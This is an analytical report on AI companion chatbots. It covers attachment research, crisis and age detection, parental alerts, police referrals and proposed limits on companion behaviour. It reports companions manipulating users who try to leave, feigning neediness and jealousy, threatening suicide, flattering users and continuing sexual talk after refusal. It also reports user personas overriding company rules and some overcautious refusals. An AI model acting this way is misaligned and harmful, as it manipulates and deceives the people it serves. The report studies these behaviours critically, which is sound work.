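The 2,028 British adults in the AI Security Institute's survey, described earlier, were also taking part in a trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had them talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing feelings or talking about itself. To do this they altered the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes:

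new state = ordinary state + λ × v

Here v is a pattern of numbers that makes the replies more relationship-seeking, and λ scales it from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Users can't easily undo the effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points out of 100 more engaging than colder chatbots, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. People who talked to these versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and scored about 6 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their emotional health was no better. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, and the confidence interval, −0.05 to 0.05, rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. These results compare them with people who used colder chatbots, not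 with people who used none.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. A relationship-seeking chatbot produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used it, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The 23% figure is better read as an early sign of possible emotional dependence (reliance that someone finds hard to stop or that crowds out other parts of life) than as a rate of addiction. People's ratings vary from week to week, so some would fit the pattern by chance, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

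Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 is at about 0.28 on the same scale, and that models are getting warmer. A company that makes its companion a little warmer to please users may also be making it harder for them to leave.

### How teenagers describe dependence

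*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had labelled as likely to come from teenagers. In many, users describe getting comfort from their companions, and using them to explore who they were and practise difficult social situations. Other posts describe attachment that had become a problem, with companions taking the place of friends and disrupting schoolwork.

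The researchers trace this to three things that make a companion feel like a partner in a relationship. It responds to what the teenager has just said, it carries on from earlier conversations, and it seems like a person. A teenager who can get comfort at 2 a.m. without risking embarrassment may start going to the companion first, and then get less practice at the disagreements and compromises that friendship involves. This path to dependence is plausible, but the researchers pieced it together from different people's posts. The 3,930 posts came from 3,523 authors, so most authors contributed only one, and nobody observed any one teenager go from support to dependence.

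Users found it hard to leave their companions partly because they felt guilt, obligation or grief, even when they knew the companion was artificial. A companion's memory makes leaving harder, since the user may also lose what feels like a shared history. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that companies let departing users take their data with them and give them emotional as well as technical support.

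None of this shows how common dependence is. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, and the software that selected quotations prioritised those about dependence and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who use companions casually also have little reason to post about them. The ages are estimates from a classifier. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled as teenage.

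Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI of every kind, and some of their findings are similar. In classrooms, children asked the AI questions they would once have asked classmates, and students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion. The worry that AI can displace other people therefore extends beyond Reddit and companions. But the review maps the kinds of risk that researchers have reported, mostly at computing conferences, and doesn't count the young people affected, so dependence might affect one teenage companion user in five or one in five hundred. Gallup's finding that young people in most countries rate the relationship as middling suggests that intense attachment is not the norm.

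### Which harms are established?

The best-established concern for adults is that a company can make them more attached to a chatbot without making them better off, as Kirk and colleagues showed in a large randomised trial. This attachment isn't always harmful, but it takes up users' time and leaves them vulnerable if the company raises its prices or closes the service.

Months of heavy use plausibly make some adults lonelier by taking time away from other people, though this is not established. The year-long studies and the trial that took AI away all support this, and they have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all their results. It is also plausible that users become less satisfied with their friends after weeks of flattery, and that a minority of users become emotionally dependent. The evidence doesn't support the claim that companions make the typical adult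 lonelier, or the marketing claim that they cure loneliness permanently.

Trials like these are far too small to detect rare, serious harm. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 people came to serious harm, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 1,500 in a million users. The Hand example in the previous section used a risk of 8 in a million. Evidence about risks that small has to come from coroners, clinicians and companies' own records.

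Some young people become attached to companions in ways that distress them, and struggle to end the attachment. Minors are plausibly at greater risk than adults, because they are still learning to handle conflict and frustration, which a companion makes easier to avoid. No study described here supports a figure for the share of teenagers harmed. The trials that found mild average results enrolled adults, so they don't show that companions are safe for a 14-year-old.

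## How can a company tell that a user is a child or in danger, and what should it do then?

A company with millions of users can't have staff read every conversation, so software has to pick out the few that may need attention. The software sometimes flags people who are joking or writing fiction, and sometimes misses people in real danger. How many mistakes a company can accept depends on what it does next. It can accept more false alarms if it only shows users a helpline number than if it sends the police, because an unwanted police visit can do much more harm.

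### From a message to an alert

Suppose a man writes to his companion at two in the morning that he can't see the point of going on. A classifier gives the message a score between 0 and 1 for risk of self-harm, say 0.7. His next message asks for a pasta recipe, which on its own would score about 0.02. If the software scored each message separately, the companion would go straight back to normal. One simple remedy is to let old scores fade gradually:

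conversation score = the larger of (new message's score) and (0.8 × previous conversation score)

After the pasta question the score is 0.56, so the companion still answers with some care. Real systems can be more complex. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), where OpenAI lists these tools, doesn't explain how it combines them.

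The company then sets thresholds, the scores above which it acts. A score above 0.5 might change the companion's reply, while one above 0.9 might bring in a member of staff. To set each threshold, the company has to judge which mistakes are worse.

Changing the reply is the mildest step. The software can add an instruction to the model's input or pass the conversation to a different model. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model because it found that this model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The drawback of switching models on a companion app is that a user who has just admitted something difficult may notice that the companion suddenly sounds like somebody else.

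The next step is a crisis referral. ChatGPT shows local helplines, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency services. Up to this point, no one else needs to know about the conversation.

Human review starts at a higher threshold. OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. If the concern is violence, they can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

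The company may then tell someone else. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert about acute distress. Adults can choose their own contact through a feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 and describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but no transcript. An hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger, so the helpline number has to appear without waiting for the team.

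The last step is to contact the police or another emergency service. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, but in *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. A few weeks later, its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm.

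### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people.

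OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its separate estimate for people includes only explicit signs. The earlier figure from Fraser and colleagues for suicide-related conversations seems to be a count of people. The number of conversations is probably higher, since one person can have several in a week.

In the same work, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people appear in more than one group, so adding the percentages would overstate the total. OpenAI warns that all of these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

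OpenAI also tested its models' replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and graded each reply on several safety conditions, so ABC7 News was wrong to conclude that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The real failure rate could be much lower.

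OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary use, replies falling short of its standard on suicide and self-harm dropped by 65%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the number of such replies that remain is unknown. If 1% of the 1.2 million people got one, that would be 12,000 people a week.

The standard for judging replies is also debatable. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge the same replies, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

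Outside testers have found more failures. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. Its result doesn't contradict the 91%, because its prompts and standard differ from OpenAI's, but it does suggest that a company's high score on its own test is weak evidence of how its product will handle teenagers' accounts a year later.

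Even a perfect score would show only that ChatGPT gave the reply OpenAI wanted. None of these tests measured what people did next, so they can't show whether the reply helped. OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact by citing expert guidance that social connection protects people from suicide. That is a good reason to encourage connection, but it doesn't show that a message from a technology company creates it. Some people will ignore the number, and a few may resent it, like the person quoted earlier who valued AI as a place to talk without "judgment or action".

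A company could test different ways of responding to users in crisis without withholding help from anyone. It could show all of them a helpline number and randomly assign some to a fixed message that ends the conversation and others to a companion that keeps talking and asks what makes calling hard. The next day, it could ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone and compare the answers.

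### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. Suppose a company applies a detector that sounds very accurate, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are at risk.

- 1.2 million users are at risk, and the detector flags 90% of them, or 1.08 million.
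- 798.8 million users are not at risk, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 8 million.

So there are about 9 million alarms, and only 12% of them are correct. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because so many people aren't at risk that even 1% of them is a large group. OpenAI acknowledges this base-rate problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

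Better specificity helps a great deal:

| Specificity | True alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% |

The table makes the detector look better than it would be in practice, because it keeps sensitivity at 90% in every row. The easiest way to raise specificity in practice is to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more people who need help. OpenAI hasn't given the sensitivity or specificity of its own detector in these publications. ChatGPT has also grown to more than a billion weekly users, which increases every count in the table by at least a quarter but leaves the percentages unchanged.

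Whether 12% is good enough depends on the response. A company should act on an alarm if

p × benefit to someone at risk > (1 − p) × harm to someone who isn't

where p is the share of alarms that are right. When p is 12%, the benefit has to be about seven times the harm. A helpline number plausibly passes. It might save a life, and a novelist who gets one by mistake loses a few seconds. She may lose more if it happens every evening, or if the software also stops her companion from discussing her book, so the company should still try to reduce false alarms.

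Calling the police is much harder to justify. If every flag from the same detector led to a call, officers would visit about 8 million people a week who were in no danger. Even if 57% of flags were correct, roughly three visits in seven would be mistakes. A mistaken visit could frighten someone, reveal their private thoughts to their family or end in a confrontation.

The real odds are worse, because far fewer people are in imminent danger than have suicidal thoughts. If one user in 100,000 is in imminent danger, that is 8,000 people a week. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 7,200 of them but raise 800,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

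This is why people have to check alarms before the company tells anyone else, but they can't check them all. At five minutes each, the 9 million alarms in the first example would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact team as small, so the software must pass the team only a tiny fraction of the conversations in which ChatGPT offers a helpline.

A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones. About 970,000 true alarms and 80,000 false ones remain each week, so 92% of the remaining alarms are right. But the two checks together miss 19% of the people at risk, and 80,000 false alarms a week is still a lot. It is also generous to assume that the mistakes are unrelated, because a dark joke that fools a classifier may well fool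 a tired reviewer who sees the same words.

### How a company estimates age

A company can treat minors differently only if it knows which users are minors. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. Other age assurance methods are meant to be more reliable, and each reduces users' privacy to a different degree.

A phone or app store can send the companion company an age range that a parent entered when setting up the device, while revealing very little else about the child. This method fails when a child borrows a parent's tablet or is given a phone that still has an adult's account on it.

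Another approach is to estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI described its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and started using the method on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. Users don't have to hand over a document for this estimate, but the company has to profile adults as well as children, and it has little data on users who are new or logged out.

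Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. A selfie is quick, but age estimates from faces are least reliable for people close to 18. A document is more precise, but some adults don't have one, and others won't want to show a passport to a service where they discuss private matters such as their marriage. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users still have to trust both companies, and Altman calls asking for ID "a privacy compromise for adults".

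Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions of age prediction gives an error rate. An example with invented figures shows why one would be useful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the model spots 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It flags 125 accounts, of which 45, or 36%, belong to adults, and it misses 20 teenagers. The share of false flags would be higher for an equally accurate model that looked for people in crisis, because they are much rarer than teenagers. If the company lowers the threshold to miss fewer teenagers, the model might catch 95 of them but also flag 20% of adults. Then 180 adults would have to either verify their age with a selfie or use a child's version of the product.

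OpenAI says it applies the under-18 settings when it isn't confident about someone's age, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's results are hard to reconcile with this. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days. ChatGPT never moved any of them to the teenage version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers were presumably adults, and their hours and habits may have led the model to classify them as adults. But a claim to be 13 surely creates some doubt about a user's age. A teenager who lies once at sign-up may therefore never get the protections.

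### What changes for a minor

Once ChatGPT classes a user as under 18, it restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also shows no advertisements and reminds the user to take breaks. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI adds that the model should not use romantic language with minors or encourage emotional dependence. Altman had also said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. This may protect some teenagers, but it also refuses a 16-year-old who is writing a story about a friend's death because she can't talk about it directly.

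How much it affects an adult to be mistaken for a minor depends on the settings the company applies to minors. An adult who uses ChatGPT for recipes might not notice, but one who has a romantic relationship with it loses the romantic part until Persona confirms her age. On Character.AI, which has ended open-ended chat for minors, she would lose the conversations altogether.

Parents get further controls if they link their account to their teenager's. They can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off memory, voice or image generation, and turn on a study mode that gives hints before answers. They can't read the conversations, but they receive alerts in a few serious situations. The first alerts covered signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced that parents would also be alerted when the company shuts a teenager's account over violent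 threats, and alerts about eating disorders followed in August.

The alerts may not arrive when a parent would expect. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. They got alerts only on accounts that had discussed such topics for weeks, and the 450 prompts produced two alerts in total. The article also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying than the low total, because one alert can cover a whole conversation.

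The testers concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, the base-rate problem may be part of the reason, since waiting for weeks of evidence helps avoid frightening parents over a song lyric. But a teenager may say only once that she wants to die, and her parents may take the lack of alerts as a sign that she is fine.

The Youth AI Safety Institute points out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders also don't know how many families have linked their accounts or how long alerts take to arrive. The feature doesn't help teenagers whose parents don't know it exists.

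### Should a company watch private conversations at all?

All of this requires the company to scan conversations that users may consider private. When OpenAI described its reviews in 2025, many people objected. Futurism quotes Stephen Hardwick, a public defender who worried about criminal defence lawyers, since they often write about crimes and need confidentiality. Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. He accepts some exceptions, including automated monitoring for serious misuse and human review of threats to life.

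Therapists already work with an exception of this kind. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a student who told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

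In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's account the previous June. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), and the company banned the account but did not call the police. OpenAI explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The software had worked and employees had checked its alert, but the company's threshold for telling anyone was too high to help.

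OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, so that a user need not spell out a target, a method and a time. A vice president, Ann O'Leary, said the company would have reported the account under the new rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. That is reassuring about this one case, but any rule looks better when someone writes it after the event. OpenAI hasn't published the number that matters, which is how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anybody.

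The comparison with therapists also has limits. A therapist uses professional training to judge one patient they have met, often many times, while a company starts by scanning a billion people and may never have more than text. *Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people, so it gives little support for reporting users who are a danger only to themselves.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about fifteen a week. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't disclose how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the whole first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The company now seems to report its own concerns to the police more often than governments ask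 it for content.

Some referrals look well founded. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and by then he had bought guns and was calling her repeatedly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A Brazilian case is less settled. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that after OpenAI alerted the FBI, Brazilian police arrested a man they accuse of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying maintenance. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. According to a report that Rijo relays, his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was writing fiction with the chatbot or whether it had encouraged him. A company that reports someone should send enough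 of the exchange for investigators to judge it fairly.

Monitoring can also put users at risk by discouraging them from confiding. A judge who dissented in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists, making dangerous patients harder to treat. Users of companions could react the same way. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people in the earlier example stopped mentioning suicide because they feared a report, 120,000 people a week would no longer see a helpline number or get a careful reply. Nobody has shown that the share is that high, but even with a smaller share, the harm could outweigh the benefit of a few hundred alerts.

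Trusted Contact avoids much of this problem because users choose in advance whom ChatGPT can alert, and it warns them before it sends anything. But it covers only people who sign up, and someone who relies on a companion because he has nobody else may have no one to name.

Teenagers don't choose who gets alerts about them, and for some, a parent is the wrong person to tell. Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father hits him, and the alert goes to his father. OpenAI's alerts share only what the company thinks a parent needs to know, but the boy could be in danger if his father merely learns that he has been confiding in someone. Another teenager may be hiding from her parents that she is gay, and an alert would lead to questions she can't safely answer.

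Companies should keep alerts to parents, because most parents would want to know that their child was suicidal, and most would help. But some children are in danger at home, so a human reviewer should look for signs of this before sending an alert. Reviewers need the authority to hold an alert back and someone else to contact when they do, such as a child protection service. A company could also let teenagers name a second adult when they set up the account, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, who would be alerted instead of a parent if the conversation suggested that the parent was the threat.

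## What should a companion never say or do?

Crisis detection matters for the few users who may be in danger, but limits on what a companion says or does apply in every conversation, even when a contented user says goodnight. The table groups the main proposals by the harm they address.

| Harm | What a companion should never do | Position for adult users |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claim to be human when the user sincerely asks | Widely agreed |
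| Deception | Claim to be conscious or truly in love | Disputed, above all in fiction |
| Deception | Pose as a doctor or therapist | Widely agreed |
| Pressure | Make a user feel guilty or afraid to leave | Widely agreed |
| Pressure | Ask for money | Widely agreed |
| Pressure | Ask to be looked after or reassured | Disputed |
| Pressure | Discourage ties to other people | Widely agreed |
| Sexual harm | Take part in romantic or sexual role-play with a minor | Widely agreed (concerns minors only) |
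| Sexual harm | Continue sexual talk that the user has refused | Widely agreed |
| Sexual harm | Offer romance or erotica to a willing adult | Disputed |
| Distorted judgement | Flatter users against their own interests | Agreed in principle, hard to define |

"Widely agreed" means hardly anyone in this debate defends the practice. Even Barthold would accept a ban on false claims of a professional licence.

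### Claims to be human, conscious or qualified

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which participants shared more personal information with a chatbot, and found the conversation more supportive, when researchers led them to believe it was human. A company whose companion falsely claims to be human can therefore obtain personal information that users might have withheld.

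Claims to be conscious are harder to judge. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. One companion told its user that its existence was "simply the truth". Another assured a woman that it would find her if it entered the real world, and she concluded that it probably did love her. No company can back up such claims. But if a user has asked for a love story, "I love you" is part of the fiction. A workable rule would let the companion speak in character, but require it to answer sincere questions honestly and forbid it from using its feelings as a reason for the user to stay or pay. The model would also have to recognise when a question is sincere.

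Users can also overrate a companion's clinical ability without being told anything false. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls this "therapeutic misconception" and suggests that simulated empathy and words such as "compassionate" in a product's description may encourage it. Only two of the articles it reviews mention the problem, so the worry is plausible but not well measured. Still, it suggests that a company can't keep to this boundary just by having the companion deny that it is a therapist.

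### Romance and erotica between adults and companions

OpenAI bars romantic and sexual role-play on accounts it classes as under 18, and few people would defend offering it to children. The most disputed question on the list is whether to offer it to adults.

The case for allowing sexual content is that adults may choose their own fiction and attachments. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study picked the app Kindroid because it generated explicit images, which Replika and Nomi did not. Removing sexual content can also hurt people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play.

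On the other hand, romance may strengthen attachment that doesn't benefit the user. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots increased every measure of attachment, including users' reliance on the chatbot and willingness to share personal information. But they varied warmth in general, so their trial can't show how much erotica adds to attachment. Users in love are also easier to pressure into spending money or time, and any age check will let some teenagers through.

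These worries seem to justify conditions on adult romance more than a ban. One condition should be that the user starts the romance. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman's romance with her chatbot began when, during a discussion of a topic, it wrote her an essay that ended by thanking "my human partner". Chen and Hiniker recommend that a companion match the intimacy a user shows instead of trying to raise it.

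The other condition is that the companion must stop when a user refuses. Two women in the study objected when their companions kept turning conversations sexual. One companion apologised and then did it again. The other replied that sexuality was part of his nature. A user who enjoys erotica one day may not want it the next, so asking for consent once at sign-up isn't enough.

### What companions say when users try to leave

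De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
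| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. About one in eight described physically holding the user back.

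On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. The audit therefore doesn't separate the companies' choices from the creators'. It also covers only the first few minutes with a simulated user. Still, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. This shows that a company can avoid most manipulative replies.

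To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. People who got a plain goodbye stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer, though by less. In another experiment with 1,160 people, this teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

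The paper's main finding, that these tactics increase engagement up to 14 times, sounds dramatic partly because engagement was close to zero without them. The teaser added about 80 seconds. The software also told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have wanted to leave. Users' replies are more informative. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were going. In 43% the user answered politely, and some reassured the companion. Curiosity and anger partly explained why people stayed, but enjoyment didn't.

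In another study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated the app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using it averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion begged the user not to go and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. After the teaser, the tactic that held people longest, the average was 43, no higher than after the neutral goodbye. A company that waits for complaints will therefore remove the begging but may keep the teaser.

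### Neediness, money and jealousy

Chen and Hiniker's interviews show what such pressure is like over months. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once life got better. He responded by asking what was worrying it. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that when companies make bots seem needy, users can feel obliged to look after them constantly.

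People disagree about whether a companion should act needy, because some adults enjoy looking after something, as owners of virtual pets do. Neediness is harder to defend when the company profits from the user's worry. Another woman's companion would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. A rule that only forbids companions from asking for money would not prevent this. The company could stop charging for messages during a quarrel, or stop its companions from picking quarrels.

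Some companions also competed with people in users' lives. One woman's companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she wasn't with it. She had already started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" to placate it. In the most serious case, a jealous character on Character.AI threatened suicide when a woman wanted to end the relationship. She was frightened even though she knew it wasn't real. Another user had created the character by adapting a book, but the company's model produced the threat.

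The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their experiences, so it can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users, but the companions' messages alone can't establish what the companies intended.

General chatbots seem less likely to turn users against other people. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent four models 368 messages based on themes from Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as a user thanking the AI for being the only one who understands. Another model labelled the replies, few of which placed AI above human company. Placing AI above human company is a sensible place to draw the line, because a companion must remain free to tell a woman that her partner's violence is dangerous.

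In all four models, however, behaviour that deepened the relationship was more common than behaviour that set limits. Kaffee and colleagues are most concerned that limits weakened as users became more vulnerable, but their results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 set the fewest limits with vulnerable users, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more.

INTIMA is more useful for describing a model's style than for counting harms. It treats a follow-up question as a possible attempt to retain the user, though sometimes a question is just kind. It also tests models from 2025 on single messages, with no persona or conversation history. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused its labels with three AI judges, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases. This suggests that the judges applied the labels consistently, but they can agree on a label that has little to do with harm.

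### Sycophancy

One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study went back to her companion because it always told her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 11 general models and found that the models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did.

The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because a ratio can't be calculated for one of the datasets. That dataset contains 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate is zero by selection. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of these cases. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 48 points more often, which would be roughly 87%.

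The endorsement often sounds measured. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with wanting to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who got a franker one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the sycophantic version led to fewer apologies.

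In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, benmtappin argues that whether a chatbot harms or helps a user depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. If she would have phoned a friend who always takes her side, comparing a flattering chatbot with a frank one overstates the harm the flattering one does her.

Users are poorly placed to protect themselves from flattery, because study participants rated sycophantic and franker replies as equally objective. Making the replies less warm didn't help either, so the limit has to apply to what the companion endorses rather than to its tone. The Stanford researchers found that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A company could also test for flattery by giving the model the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checking whether it tells both people they were right.

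### How a company builds a boundary in, and how each layer fails

If a company decides that its companion must never discourage a user from leaving, it can put this rule into the product in four places.

A written specification describes how the model should behave. If it says only "respect the user's autonomy", two employees may disagree about whether answering a goodbye with "Already? Sleep well!" is a breach. A better rule is that when a user says goodbye, the companion says goodbye, with no question, teaser or appeal to its own feelings.

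Staff or another model then write example conversations in which the companion lets people go, and the company trains its model to produce similar replies. The model may learn the rule only for situations like those in the examples. Kaffee and colleagues saw this kind of unevenness when they found that all four models explained their technical limits to users who said that a model was "growing", but often set no limit when users described relying on them. Other training can also work against the rule, for example if it uses ratings from users who reward flattery.

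Persona instructions, the text above the user's message, are easier to change. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of stress management, the companion's instructions include "You are not a therapist, doctor, crisis service, or diagnostic tool". They also tell it to sound like "a calm, emotionally intelligent friend", which may shape users' expectations more than the disclaimer does.

A user-written persona reaches the model as text, just as the company's rules do, and the two can conflict. There may be one line telling the model never to discourage users from leaving, and three paragraphs describing a jealous lover who can't bear to be abandoned. After a hundred messages in character, the model may well follow the persona over the rule. That may be how the suicide threat on Character.AI came about. The company can tell the model that the company's rules take priority, but it should also screen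 personas before publishing them and test popular ones by simulating a few hundred goodbyes.

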